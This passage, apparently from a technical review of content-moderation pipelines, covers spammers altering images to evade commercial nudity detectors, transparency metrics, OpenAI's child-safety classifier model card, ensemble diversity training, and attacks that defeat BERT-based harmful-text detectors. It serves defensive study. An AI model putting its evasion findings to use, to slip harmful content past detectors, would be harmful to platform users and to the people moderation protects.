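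Yuan and colleagues' detector, Malèna, exploits both requirements. It first converts the files to a common form and discards any image that contains neither text nor a QR code. (All 250 of these advertisements that the researchers had collected by hand carried contact details.) Malèna next locates the people in the image and runs a pornography classifier on each of those regions separately. If it finds explicit content, it sends the image to four widely used explicit-content detectors and counts the image only if at least one of them fails to flag it.

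Yuan and colleagues reported 91% precision and 85% recall for Malèna. If that recall held across the whole collection, it contained roughly 4,700 such images. This estimate assumes that the test images were typical of the rest, which is hard to ensure when the people who make such images are trying to avoid detection.

Of the images that counted, 35.6% passed all four outside detectors. Blocking any image flagged by at least one of the four would therefore have stopped nearly two-thirds. Unlike the laboratory results, this figure measures joint evasion by images that people made for profit and posted.

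The collection method probably raised the figure. The researchers left out images that all four detectors flagged, and they could collect only images still on the two sites, after the sites' own checks had removed the easier cases. Baidu runs Tieba and supplies one of the four detectors, so if Tieba screened uploads with similar software, the collection would contain fewer images that this detector catches. A platform that ran all four detectors on every upload might have seen a smaller share pass.

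A single campaign also used 1,325 of the altered images to promote more than seven sexual apps, so about a third of the sample may reflect one group's habits. If the total was 4,000, about 1,424 images passed all four detectors. Without the campaign, the share that passed could be anywhere from 4% to 53%, depending on how many of the campaign's images were among the 1,424.

The 35.6% figure also doesn't show whether the detectors' failures were correlated. Four detectors with independent errors would produce the same figure if each passed about 77% of the images.

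In some of the images, the spammers had also disguised the contact details, apparently to get past OCR. These images were meant to evade a text check and a picture check together. The four outside detectors looked only for explicit content, so the study shows that people attempt to evade both checks but doesn't measure how often they succeed.

The spammers did not try to hide their alterations from viewers, who only had to recognise what the picture showed. Most of the theory and many of the experiments described earlier assume a strict limit on how much an image may change, so they could overestimate protection against this sort of advertising, which still works when the picture is ugly.

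Yuan and colleagues traced the images to 3,552 accounts on the two sites. Of these, 1,676 (47%) were hijacked legitimate accounts, so a respectable account history was weak evidence that an image was harmless. The images led to 663 contacts, including web addresses, messaging accounts and QR codes, or about six images per contact. Some spammers apparently took other people's advertisements and erased the original contact details.

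These findings cover two Chinese sites and the detectors available by 2019, so they are poor evidence of how often altered images pass today. They do show that some spammers were already routinely evading several commercial detectors at once seven years ago.

### Accuracy and error in transparency reports

Platforms have data that outside researchers cannot collect, such as how many images they blocked at upload. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish some of this information at least once a year, and very large platforms and search engines must do so twice a year. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026.

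Article 15 of the Act sets out the general reporting duty. According to the European Commission, reports must include the number of items taken down and the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* adds that platforms must report the proportion of decisions made with full or partial automation and how many internal appeals upheld or reversed the original decision. Platforms break the data down by type of content, member state and month. The tables on automation also cover precision and recall.

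None of those breakdowns separates the text detector's results from the picture classifier's, or deliberate evasion from ordinary error, so readers cannot use them to work out what a second detector contributes, even if every number is correct.

Accuracy figures also need careful reading. If a service receives a million images and 1,000 of them violate its rules, software that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9% but a recall of zero. Accuracy can mean something different if a platform calculates it from appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 images, 500 uploaders appeal and 200 of them win. Dividing 200 by 10,000 gives an error rate of 2%, but 40% of the challenged decisions were wrong. If another 1,300 uploaders were wrongly blocked and did not appeal, the true share of wrongful removals was 15%. Appeals also cannot reveal violating images that the platform failed to remove,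 because their uploaders have no reason to appeal.

Experts raised this problem before the DSA existed. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that a group commissioned by Facebook in 2019 asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. The group also wanted reversal rates published, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, but according to the article it already used them internally. The objection is partly valid, since annotators often disagree about what counts as a violation. But a platform could publish its rate of disagreement alongside its recall, as the better benchmarks do.

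Outsiders can check some of what platforms report, because the DSA also requires a statement of reasons for individual moderation decisions to be entered in a public database. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests whether Instagram's DSA data is consistent across these different records. Such a comparison can reveal contradictions, but it can't establish whether a removed picture broke the rules, because the database describes decisions and does not contain the pictures. Professional auditors have more access, and KPMG (2026) found that DSA audit outcomes were steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained challenging.

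### Images missing from the counts

If an altered image gets past every detector and nobody reports it, the platform doesn't know that it has published a violation, so the image isn't counted in its figures for removals, appeals or errors. This creates a selection bias in the figures, because they leave out the most successful evasions.

Suppose people upload 1,000 violating images in a year. The detectors stop 800, and users report 50 of the 200 that get through. The platform knows about 850 violations, of which its detectors missed 50, so their miss rate appears to be 6% when it is really 20%. The next year people upload another 1,000, but evaders have improved and the detectors stop only 600. Users report 40 of the 400 that get through. The apparent miss rate is still 6% (40 out of 640), and removals have fallen by a quarter. A reader of the platform's reports could reasonably conclude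 that users were uploading fewer violating images.

Counts can also mislead in the opposite direction. ROOST, which develops free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that reports to child-safety hotlines may rise as more organisations obtain detection tools, even if the amount of abuse does not, because the hotlines' figures reflect rates of detection and reporting. OpenAI explains in its child-safety report for the first half of 2025 that it may report the same piece of content more than once, for example when it finds it in different places, so the totals are not counts of distinct images.

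A platform can avoid the selection problem by having people review a random sample of everything it has published, flagged or not. The sample has to be large. If 200 violating images remain among a million, a sample of 10,000 will contain two on average, and the estimate will be very rough.

A cheaper method uses the overlap between two detectors. Ecologists do something similar when they catch and mark some animals, later catch a second batch, and infer the size of the population from how many in the second batch carry marks. For detectors A and B, and ignoring false alarms, the formula is

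estimated total = (number A caught × number B caught) / number both caught.

In the earlier example with 1,000 violating images, the picture classifier caught 900 and the text detector 800. If their errors were independent, both would catch 720 of the same images, and the formula would correctly give a total of 1,000. But when small and blurred images were hard for both, about 742 images were caught twice, and the formula gives 970. Together the detectors found about 958, so the operator would believe that 12 images had escaped when the real number was 42. The method is therefore least accurate in the pipelines that most need it, because correlated failures make its estimate of missed images too low.

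Yuan and colleagues collected images from public sites, so their data leaves out different cases. It includes images that got past the sites' checks but not the uploads that the sites blocked, which means nobody can calculate an attack success rate from it. A platform could look for the missing cases by running a new detector over both its blocked and its published images, but it would still miss any image that also evaded the new detector.

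### OpenAI's model card for a child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It also published a model card, a document that sets out a model's intended use, performance and limitations. ROOST calls this card the first for a classifier of such material. Model cards have been common elsewhere in AI since researchers proposed them in 2019, but in April 2026 François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that child-safety models came with little standard documentation, and that organisations often gave up on the models because they could not evaluate them.

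OpenAI (2026) divides the evaluation into an offline part, an online part and tests by partner companies. The offline part uses images held out from training. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, so developers cannot simply assemble a test set. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) allowed OpenAI to train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases. The card gives results for photographs and for AI-generated images, and also by estimated age, race and sex. It also describes in detail how precision and recall trade off, which an organisation needs to know to choose a threshold.

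The online part of the evaluation used images that people had uploaded to OpenAI. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes the evaluation as early and internal.

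The two results are equivalent. If the number of abusive images stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, the share of flags that are right must rise by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92. The published comparison would fit a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%. It indicates that reviewers would have about half as many images to look at, which matters a good deal when the work is distressing, but not how many of their remaining cases would be false alarms.

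Partners' results are closer to an absolute figure. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at one company, fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two rates are not directly comparable, because fal's covers only the highest scores and counts confirmed images, while invideo AI's counts bans.

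### Why precision changes when a classifier goes into use

According to ROOST, the card explains why precision on held-out data can look very different on real traffic. Much of the difference comes from the rarity of violations, as in the earlier examples. In terms of odds, the number of correct flags for each wrong one, the relationship is:

odds that a flag is right = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (violating images / permitted images).

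The first fraction, recall divided by the false-alarm rate, depends on the classifier, its threshold and the kinds of images that arrive. The second, the ratio of violating to permitted images, depends only on the collection of images. For a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first fraction is 900. In a test set that is half violating and half permitted, this classifier makes 900 correct flags for each wrong one, and its precision is 99.9%. On a service where one upload in 10,000 is violating, it makes about 9 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones, and its precision is about 8%.

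The classifier's place in the pipeline can reduce precision further. If matching against fingerprints of known images has already removed nine-tenths of the violating uploads, the odds that a flagged image is a real violation fall by another factor of ten, and the classifier's precision drops below 1%. An operator who compared that figure with the 99.9% from the test set might wrongly conclude that the classifier was broken, even though the model hasn't changed and the whole pipeline finds more violations than the classifier would alone.

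### A classifier within a larger system

OpenAI treats the classifier as one part of a child-safety system, and the card has a section on how to integrate it. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guidance for developers, recommends using classifiers alongside hash matching. OpenAI already combined the two itself. In 2025, it described matching uploads against known images, running a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for new ones, and having a specialist team report what it found to NCMEC.

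The new classifier produces risk scores that help reviewers decide which images to examine first. Access is free but requires OpenAI's approval, and ROOST says organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. A developer without trained reviewers would not qualify. ROOST's free software, Coop, provides a review queue, a record of decisions and a connection to NCMEC.

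Under this arrangement, a person reviews a flagged image before the most serious consequences follow, so a false alarm takes up reviewers' time but need not lead to a report about an innocent user. The operator can also use the steady supply of reviewers' decisions to calculate precision on its own traffic. The partners' figures relied on these decisions.

### Who measured, and who could repeat it

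The field study, the transparency reports and the model card rest on different kinds of access, which affects how far outsiders can verify them.

| Evidence | Who measured | What they counted | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | University and academy researchers in the US and China | Published advertisements that Malèna flagged and at least one outside detector passed | Researchers able to collect a new sample from public pages |
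| DSA transparency reports | The platforms themselves | Removals, appeals, automated decisions and their error rates | Regulators and auditors; outsiders can compare public records |
| OpenAI's model card | OpenAI, with data from NCMEC and results from partners | Results on held-out images, flags on users' uploads and partners' confirmed cases | Approved users, on their own traffic; few people can lawfully hold the test images |

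Yuan and colleagues had no stake in defending the platforms' moderation products, and other researchers could repeat their method, though not on posts the sites had since removed. But Yuan and colleagues did not have the platforms' logs. The platforms do, but they also choose the samples and procedures used to calculate their own error rates, and a low rate helps their reputation.

OpenAI had a similar interest in a good result, though its openness about limitations in the model card counts in its favour. Most of the early commentary also comes from people with a stake in the release. ROOST was a launch partner, and Camille François, who works there, co-wrote the article with Rodriguez and three others. Their praise for publishing the card is reasonable, but it does not replace repeating the tests. They also note that the other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders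 cannot tell whether OpenAI's classifier performs better or worse than the rest.

According to ROOST, OpenAI uses the card to call for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools. They are harder to benchmark than ordinary nudity classifiers because the law prevents testers from sharing the images. An authorised body could keep the images, run each developer's model on them and release only the results. If it recorded every model's decision on every image, it could also measure how much one classifier adds to another.

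## Training detectors to fail on different images

An operator who finds that two detectors miss the same images can replace one of them or retrain them to make different mistakes. Replacing one may achieve little, because products from different companies can contain the same pretrained component or have been trained on the same images. Retraining has reduced shared failures in experiments, but attacks designed around the new training have erased much of the reported gain.

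### Why detectors with different names share weaknesses

Models that learn from the same pictures tend to rely on the same clues, including unreliable ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, separately trained two groups of five image classifiers on the same collection of tiny colour photographs. Images altered to fool one group cut the other group's accuracy from 88.9% to 8.6%. When each group mixed four designs, accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 10.6%. The two groups always had matching designs, so the test cannot show how much of the overlap in their errors came from the shared data.

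Few developers train a whole model. They usually add a small classifier to a pretrained feature extractor and inherit its weaknesses, which is probably why alterations aimed at one CLIP-based detector in *RAID* also defeated the other two. Training methods can also give models shared weaknesses. In the 2026 study of systemic adversarial robustness, digit classifiers became easier to defeat as a group after they all learned from one teacher's labels. Combining models does not by itself guarantee robustness, according to *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021), because the models may share a large portion of their vulnerabilities.

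A buyer comparing two classifiers should therefore ask which feature extractor each one uses, where its training images came from, and who or what labelled them.

### Adding altered images to the training set

The hardened models in earlier experiments came from adversarial training. The developer takes a training image, searches for a small alteration that makes the current model misclassify it, and trains the model to give the altered image its original label. The developer has to repeat the search throughout training because old alterations stop working as the model changes.

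Training can go wrong if the search for alterations is too simple. *PubDef* (2023) describes how training with a quick one-step search on the model itself can settle on a model for which that search finds only weak alterations. Ensemble adversarial training is meant to avoid this by taking alterations from other trained models. *CARE* (2024) reports that, in tests for security applications, the defence success rate was 80% after training on alterations made against a single stand-in model and more than 95% with alterations made against a group.

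The benefit shrinks when attackers use a type of alteration that the training left out. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that omitting one family of alterations from the training set raised attack success to 64.1% and 66.2% in two tests where the training and test images came from different collections. Training on a wider range of alterations helped, but did not fully make up for the change of collection. A platform would face both problems, since its users keep uploading new kinds of pictures and evaders keep changing their methods.

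In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), adversarially trained classifiers resisted attack better when combined by voting than they did individually.

### Penalising models that fail together

Adversarial training makes each model harder to fool, but nothing in it requires the models to differ. Diversity training, which Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced in 2019, trains several models together and penalises them when the same change to an image would raise all their losses. If gₐ and g_b are the loss gradients of two models, the penalty is

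log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

with the sum running over every pair of models. The exponential gives the most weight to the best-aligned pair, so the penalty roughly follows the largest cosine in the group. A multiplier sets how much the penalty counts against ordinary accuracy. The method also needed a change to the networks, because a common component made many gradient values exactly zero and left the penalty with little to work on.

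The table gives the accuracy of five-model ensembles on the tiny photographs. The figures for altered images are from the most damaging of five attacks, all prepared on substitute models.

| Training | Unaltered images | Smaller alterations | Larger alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Diversity training | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
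| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Diversity training made models much more robust than ordinary training did, but ensemble adversarial training did better and reduced accuracy on unaltered images less. Combining the two methods gave the most robustness. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only attackers who relied on transfer, and they left alterations prepared on diverse ensembles to future work. The results therefore provide little evidence of robustness against an attacker who copies the defence or can inspect the models.

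*TRS* (2021) changed the penalty in two ways. In diversity training, the penalty is lowest when two models' gradients point in opposite directions, so any small change that helps one model hurts the other. TRS uses the absolute value of the cosine, which makes the penalty lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. It also encourages the models to be smooth because, under the theory described earlier, low gradient similarity guarantees little unless they are. Smoothness is hard to control directly, so TRS searches the area around each training image for the point where the models' gradients are longest and penalises their length there.

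The next table gives accuracy under one standard white-box attack. It includes *DVERGE* (2020), which trains each model on alterations made to fool the others, and two reduced versions of TRS. Even the larger alterations in this table are a third smaller than the "smaller" ones in the previous table of photographs.

| Training | Digits, smaller alterations | Digits, larger | Photographs, smaller | Photographs, larger |
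|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | 4.1% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS without smoothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS with smoothing only at the image itself | 73.4% | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Penalising similar gradients without smoothing gave no protection, as the theory suggests. Full TRS did much better, but the ensemble still classified only 15.1% of photographs correctly under this attack. Another attack, which limited the alteration differently, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.4% on digits and 0.1% on photographs at the stronger of two settings.

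An operator could use these methods to train two nudity classifiers of its own. The methods are a poor fit for a pipeline that pairs OCR with a nudity classifier, because the two do different jobs, and a customer of a commercial service usually cannot retrain it. The tests also measured the group's combined answer, so they do not show how often an altered image would pass every member under a rule that flags an image when any member does.

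### What later attackers found

Diversity training did badly when *TRS* re-tested it. It had also done badly in 2020, when *DVERGE* reported that the accuracy of an eight-model ensemble fell from 92.4% on unaltered images to 38.8%, 9.4% and 0.9% as the alterations grew.

The same paper reports a suspicious result for ADP, a related method that encourages models to differ in the wrong answers they consider likely. At one size of alteration, an eight-model ADP ensemble had an accuracy of 4.9% against white-box attackers, who have full access to the models, and 0.4% against outsiders using transfer attacks. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so the white-box test must have missed alterations that work. A common cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't help an attacker find such alterations even though the model is easy to fool. Testing a defence with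 this fault only with attacks that depend on its gradients overstates its robustness.

A 2024 defence combined judgments from several layers of one model at several resolutions, and its accuracy under attack seemed to be 62% on photographs of ten kinds of object. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found severe gradient masking in the defence and used adaptive attacks to reduce its accuracy to 11%. Re-tests also need checking. An earlier version of this one had a bug that made the alterations to the images ten times larger than the defence's limit.

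A TRS ensemble is weaker if a system uses only one of its members. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) studied systems that pick a member at random for each image. None of the individual classifiers trained with TRS, DVERGE or ADP was robust, and an attack designed for random selection was much more effective than a standard attack against TRS and DVERGE. This doesn't apply directly to a pipeline that runs every detector, but a staged pipeline that lets one such classifier clear an image by itself would lose the protection of the others.

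Another response is to prove robustness instead of measuring it with attacks. *CEAR* (2026) combines diversity, smoothing and certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a proof shows that no alteration up to a given size can change the answer. It compares two ways of combining the models. An optimised median did better for small alterations and confident predictions, while fixed weights with varied noise did better for larger alterations and less confident ones. A proof holds whatever method the attacker uses, but only up to the stated size, so it may not cover changes as obvious as those in the pornographic advertisements on Tieba and Weibo.

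### Rewriting text before judging it

Evaders may word or spell the text in a picture so that it misleads the text classifier, even if OCR reads every character correctly. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to handle many kinds of textual alteration at once. In their framework, a language model rewrites a text several times without changing its meaning, a detector scores the original and each rewrite, and the average score determines how the text is classified. If an evader has found a wording that scores low, other wordings of the same message should score higher and raise the average. The researchers used an open language model because many others restrict their responses to harmful text.

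The paper gives a lower limit on how often this should work:

probability of a correct decision ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²).

N is the number of new versions, σ² is the variance of the detector's score across texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between the average score and the threshold. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, nine new versions guarantee a correct decision at least 77.5% of the time. But the formula assumes that the scores are uncorrelated, and versions that one language model derived from the same text probably get similar scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula no longer guarantees anything in this example. It also assumes that the uploaded text has the same expected score as the new versions, although an evader chose that text for its low score.

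The experiments are better evidence. Chai and colleagues used 998 posts for hate speech, 6,425 for rumours and 10,319 for extremism. They assumed that attackers knew the details of the detector. The table shows attack success rates on the rumour posts under the most damaging of four existing attacks.

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| BERT, a widely used text classifier | 75.0% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 63.4% |
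| BERT with rewriting | 31.9% |
| Best earlier method that combines five detectors | 24.4% |
| Five detectors with rewriting | 19.7% |

An earlier method that uses a language model to clean the text had a rate of 34.5%, so most of the improvement over plain BERT seems to come from simply using a language model. Adding four more detectors reduced the rate further, even though the paper describes all four as BERT variants. Less similar detectors might do better.

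Their full system adds adversarial training and gives less weight to scores that vary a lot. They compared it with earlier methods that they had upgraded to use the same five detectors. The full system let through 10.6% of texts altered by attacks it had trained on and 13.2% of those altered by a new attack, compared with about 15% for the best upgraded method on the new attack. The new attack was not entirely unfamiliar, because it combined changes at several levels of the text and the training had covered each level separately. None of the four attacks was designed specifically to defeat rewriting.

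All of these texts started as typed posts, and those in the rumour collection averaged about 21 words. Pictures often contain fewer words, which gives a language model less context to interpret them. OCR can also drop a word, and rewriting will not reliably restore it. If OCR misreads a harmless word, the language model might turn it into a harmful one. The published results do not cover any of these cases.

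### Judging a prompt and an image together

*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, April 2025) describes a classifier for image generators that examines the user's prompt and the picture together. It uses CLIP to extract features from both, then cross-attention to relate the words to parts of the picture.

They trained and validated the joint classifier on a million pairs of requests and pictures. Half the pairs were unsafe, including 20,000 altered examples. They compared it with three existing filters that each judge only one kind of input. Given four requests, an attack that altered both the request and the picture got past the existing filters 80% to 85% of the time and past the joint classifier 3.8% of the time. On requests written by people, the joint classifier found 92.9% of unsafe cases with a precision of 85.2%. The most precise existing filter found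 78.6% with a precision of 87.9%.

Adversarial training alone, rather than judging words and picture together, might explain much of the large fall in attack success. Muneer and Woo made the altered training examples with the same family of attacks that they used in this test, and they do not report giving the existing filters the same training. On attacks that altered only the request, the existing filters already let through less than 10%, and the joint classifier did worse than at least one of them in two of eight comparisons. The safe and unsafe training pictures also came from different sources, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the source as well as the content.

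An image generator's operator receives the request as exact characters, whereas a platform has to read the words from an uploaded photograph, where an evader can alter them. Muneer and Woo's data is also entirely in English, and their unsafe pictures are AI-generated. Their results therefore support further tests of joint models on photographs with text, but can't be used to predict the outcome of those tests.

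### One joint model or several separate ones

A joint model makes most sense for violations that exist only in the combination of image and text, like the rubbish tip and its caption. An advantage of separate models is that an alteration aimed at one may barely affect another, as in some of the *RAID* tests.

Tests of complete systems are inconclusive. The KidsNanny results on images with text favoured a separate OCR stage, but they came from a small sample and an unreliable comparison with ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images directly.

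An operator can run a joint model alongside separate picture and text detectors, and flag an upload if any of the three does. Suppose 1,000 violating uploads include 600 with explicit pictures, 300 with explicit words and 100 whose pictures and words are harmful only in combination. If the picture classifier misses 10% of the first group, the text detector misses 20% of the second, and neither catches any of the third, together they miss 220. A joint model that misses 15% of every group misses 150. All three together would miss about 33 if their errors were independent.

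Now suppose evaders learn to alter these images so that 90% get past the joint model, and the alterations don't affect the other two detectors. A platform that used only the joint model would publish 900 of the images, while one that ran all three detectors would publish about 200. The older detectors are therefore worth keeping even if the joint model beats them on every benchmark. They would offer less protection if the joint model shared a feature extractor with the picture classifier.

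### Costs in computing, delay and accuracy

Adversarial training requires more computation during training, but the finished model is no slower. If the search for each alteration takes ten steps, the developer needs about eleven passes through the model for every training image instead of one. Penalties that compare models add computation for every pair of models, and five models make ten pairs.

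Running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one of similar size. They can run at the same time, so the delay need not grow as much. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tries to reduce the computing an ensemble needs by pruning, which removes parts of an adversarially trained model while trying to keep its robustness. Rewriting is harder to speed up, because the detectors cannot score a new version until the language model has written it. If five detectors score the original text and nine new versions, each text needs 50 scores. KidsNanny's language-model stage made each image take about ten times as long, even without rewriting.

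The largest drawback may be lower accuracy on ordinary images. In the 2019 experiment, diversity training raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.1% to 16.0%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues later added their own method to TRS and made the ensembles more robust against black-box attacks, but accuracy fell slightly on photographs of ten kinds of object and more noticeably on photographs of a hundred kinds. Even a small loss can affect many people on a platform. If retraining raised a classifier's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 more pictures in every million uploads.

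## Running the pipeline: thresholds, testing and human review

An operator that rents its detectors usually can't retrain them, but it can set the thresholds, choose which images people review, and test the whole pipeline. It can also use evidence from outside the image, which an evader can't change by altering pixels.

### Thresholds from the costs of mistakes

An operator can set each category's threshold according to the losses from the two possible mistakes. With a single threshold for every category, a missed spam advertisement counts as much as a missed intimate image. Let p be the probability that an image breaks a rule, M the loss from publishing an image that breaks it, W the loss from blocking one that doesn't, and R the cost of a human review. The expected loss is pM for publishing, (1 − p)W for blocking, and R for review if the reviewer is always right. The overall expected loss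 is lowest when the operator publishes images with p below R/M, blocks those with p above 1 − R/W, and sends the rest to a person.

The costs in this table are invented, with R set at 1.

| Category | M | W | Publish below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 5 | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Nudity on a service that bans it | 10 | 20 | 10% | 95% |
| Intimate image shared without consent | 500 | 20 | 0.2% | 95% |

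Nobody can measure M and W precisely, but writing them down makes the operator's priorities explicit and lets other people dispute them. If reviewers fall behind, the operator can raise R, the value placed on their time. Doubling R narrows the review band for spam from 20–80% to 40–60%.

To convert a detector's score into p, the operator has people label a random sample of images from each range of scores. If 40 out of 200 sampled images with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 break the rule, p is about 20% for that range, even though the scores are above 0.8. A picture score isn't enough for the last row of the table, because no classifier can determine from the pixels whether someone consented. That evidence has to come from a hash match or a report.

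Thresholds set this way deal with ordinary errors, but not with deliberate evasion. An evader can alter an explicit image until it scores, say, 0.05. Almost all images that score this low are harmless, so a threshold low enough to catch the altered one would flag too many of them.

### Disagreements between detectors

If one nudity classifier gives a picture 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, their average is 0.50, the same as for a picture that both scored 0.50. But the disagreement may mean that someone altered the picture to fool one of the classifiers. Averaging hides this disagreement, so it is better to send the picture to a person for review.

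A disagreement between detectors is informative only if they should have agreed. An explicit photograph without words will get a high picture score and an empty OCR result, and sending many such cases to reviewers would waste their time. It is more useful to compare, for example, two picture classifiers, or a vision-language model with the separate detectors whose tasks overlap with its own.

The operator also has to decide whether to publish an image while it waits for human review. If the service does publish it, an attacker needs to fool only one of the two classifiers to get it online for a few hours. For the most harmful categories, a confident flag from either classifier should be enough to hold an image back.

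### When the queue is four times too long

Suppose the detectors disagree on 20,000 images a day and the reviewers can handle 5,000. The operator estimates from past reviews how often each kind of image breaks the rules and how many people are likely to see it. Multiplying the two gives the average number of harmful views one review prevents, if the review happens before anyone sees the image.

| Group | Images | Share violating | Expected views of each | Harmful views prevented per review |
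|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| B | 2,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| C | 4,000 | 5% | 600 | 30 |
| D | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The order of review makes a large difference.

| Order of review | Violating images found | Harmful views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| As they arrive | 425 | 147,500 |
| Highest risk first (A, then half of B) | 1,300 | 260,000 |
| Highest risk × reach first (B, then most of C) | 350 | 490,000 |

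The third order prevents 83% of the harmful views but finds fewer violating images than reviewing in no particular order. Whether it is the right choice depends on the harm. Fifty views of an intimate image can be devastating if the viewers are the victim's colleagues. If group A contains suspected intimate images and the operator counts each view of them as three times as harmful as a view in the other groups, A moves ahead of C. At 14 times, A also moves ahead of B.

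Ready-made tools might not make this calculation. OpenAI's guidance for developers mentions a Google classifier that assigns each image a review priority. That priority reflects how likely the image is to be abusive, so an operator would have to add reach and severity.

Whatever the review order, 15,000 images a day go unreviewed, and the backlog would pass 100,000 within a week. The operator needs a default for these images, and one option is to publish them but keep them out of recommendations. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, by the British minister responsible for online safety (Murray, 2026), describes such a measure, which would protect children from suspected illegal content in recommender feeds while a service assesses it. In the example, the third order leaves 100,000 harmful views. If limiting recommendations cut those by 90%, 10,000 would remain, but 13,650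 permitted images would also lose most of their audience for a time.

Reach is hard to predict, so the operator should reorder the review queue as views accumulate. It should also reserve some reviews for a random sample of all uploads, including those that every detector passed. An image that fools every detector never enters the queue, because the detectors don't disagree about it. OpenAI writes that its experts review content for child sexual exploitation only when a classifier flags possible abuse. Under such a rule, reviewers would not see an image that every classifier missed. A random sample can correct the operator's estimates over time, but it rarely finds individual evasions.

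People in the industry disagree about how much to rely on human reviewers. Shubham Rangadal, founder of a company that makes pornography-blocking software, told Business Standard in July 2026 that AI should prioritise cases and leave judgment on sensitive ones to trained experts. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, calls the traditional system of appeals and human review "expensive, slow, and increasingly unsustainable". He co-founded a company whose language model applies a written policy, so an operator can correct a recurring mistake by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier. Both are describing what they sell, but their proposals are compatible. For example, if reviewers keep overturning flags on breast-examination leaflets, the operator could edit the policy so that those leaflets are no longer sent for review.

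### Signals that survive an altered image

Suppose an image has a 1% chance of breaking the rules, judging by its scores, and carries a web address that is 50 times as common among violating images as among permitted ones. The address raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%, provided it adds information that the scores didn't capture. That is enough to put the image into the review band for any category in the first table. The evidence is much stronger for some signals than for others, and all of them reduce users' privacy to some extent.

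An account's past violations are a reason to check its posts more closely, but a clean record is a poor reason to skip a check, since spammers on the two Chinese sites often used hijacked accounts. Using account history requires keeping records of what people posted, perhaps for years. Ofcom now recommends that certain services ban users who share child sexual abuse content, and Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* adds that services will have to stop them returning. Enforcing such bans takes even more data, because a service has to keep something like device details or proof of identity to recognise a returning user.

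**Payment and advertiser checks.** Payment doesn't guarantee that an advertiser is safe, as the pornographic advertisements on Meta's platforms showed. Verifying advertisers' identities should make it harder for banned advertisers to return, but the AI Forensics findings don't measure that. Verification requires identity documents and payment details, which may deter sex educators and others who have good reason to use a pseudonym.

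There is better evidence for checking links. The advertisements that Yuan and colleagues collected averaged about six images per contact, so blocking one address could stop several images even if they all evaded the classifiers. But spammers can replace a blocked address, and some disguised theirs. Following links in private messages would reveal a lot about what people read and discuss, much more than comparing links in public posts with a list of known bad addresses.

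User reports can reveal that a person in a picture did not agree to its publication, which no detector can determine. But reports usually come after someone has seen the image, and some are false. Article 23 of the EU's DSA requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, the processing of reports from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Victims also give up some privacy by reporting, because the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires a report of an intimate image to include contact details.

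A single campaign accounted for about a third of the altered images in the Chinese study. Identifying a coordinated campaign may require linking accounts by device or network address, which can expose someone who keeps a separate anonymous account for a support group. Legitimate campaigns can also look coordinated, as when many people post similar pictures about breast cancer every October.

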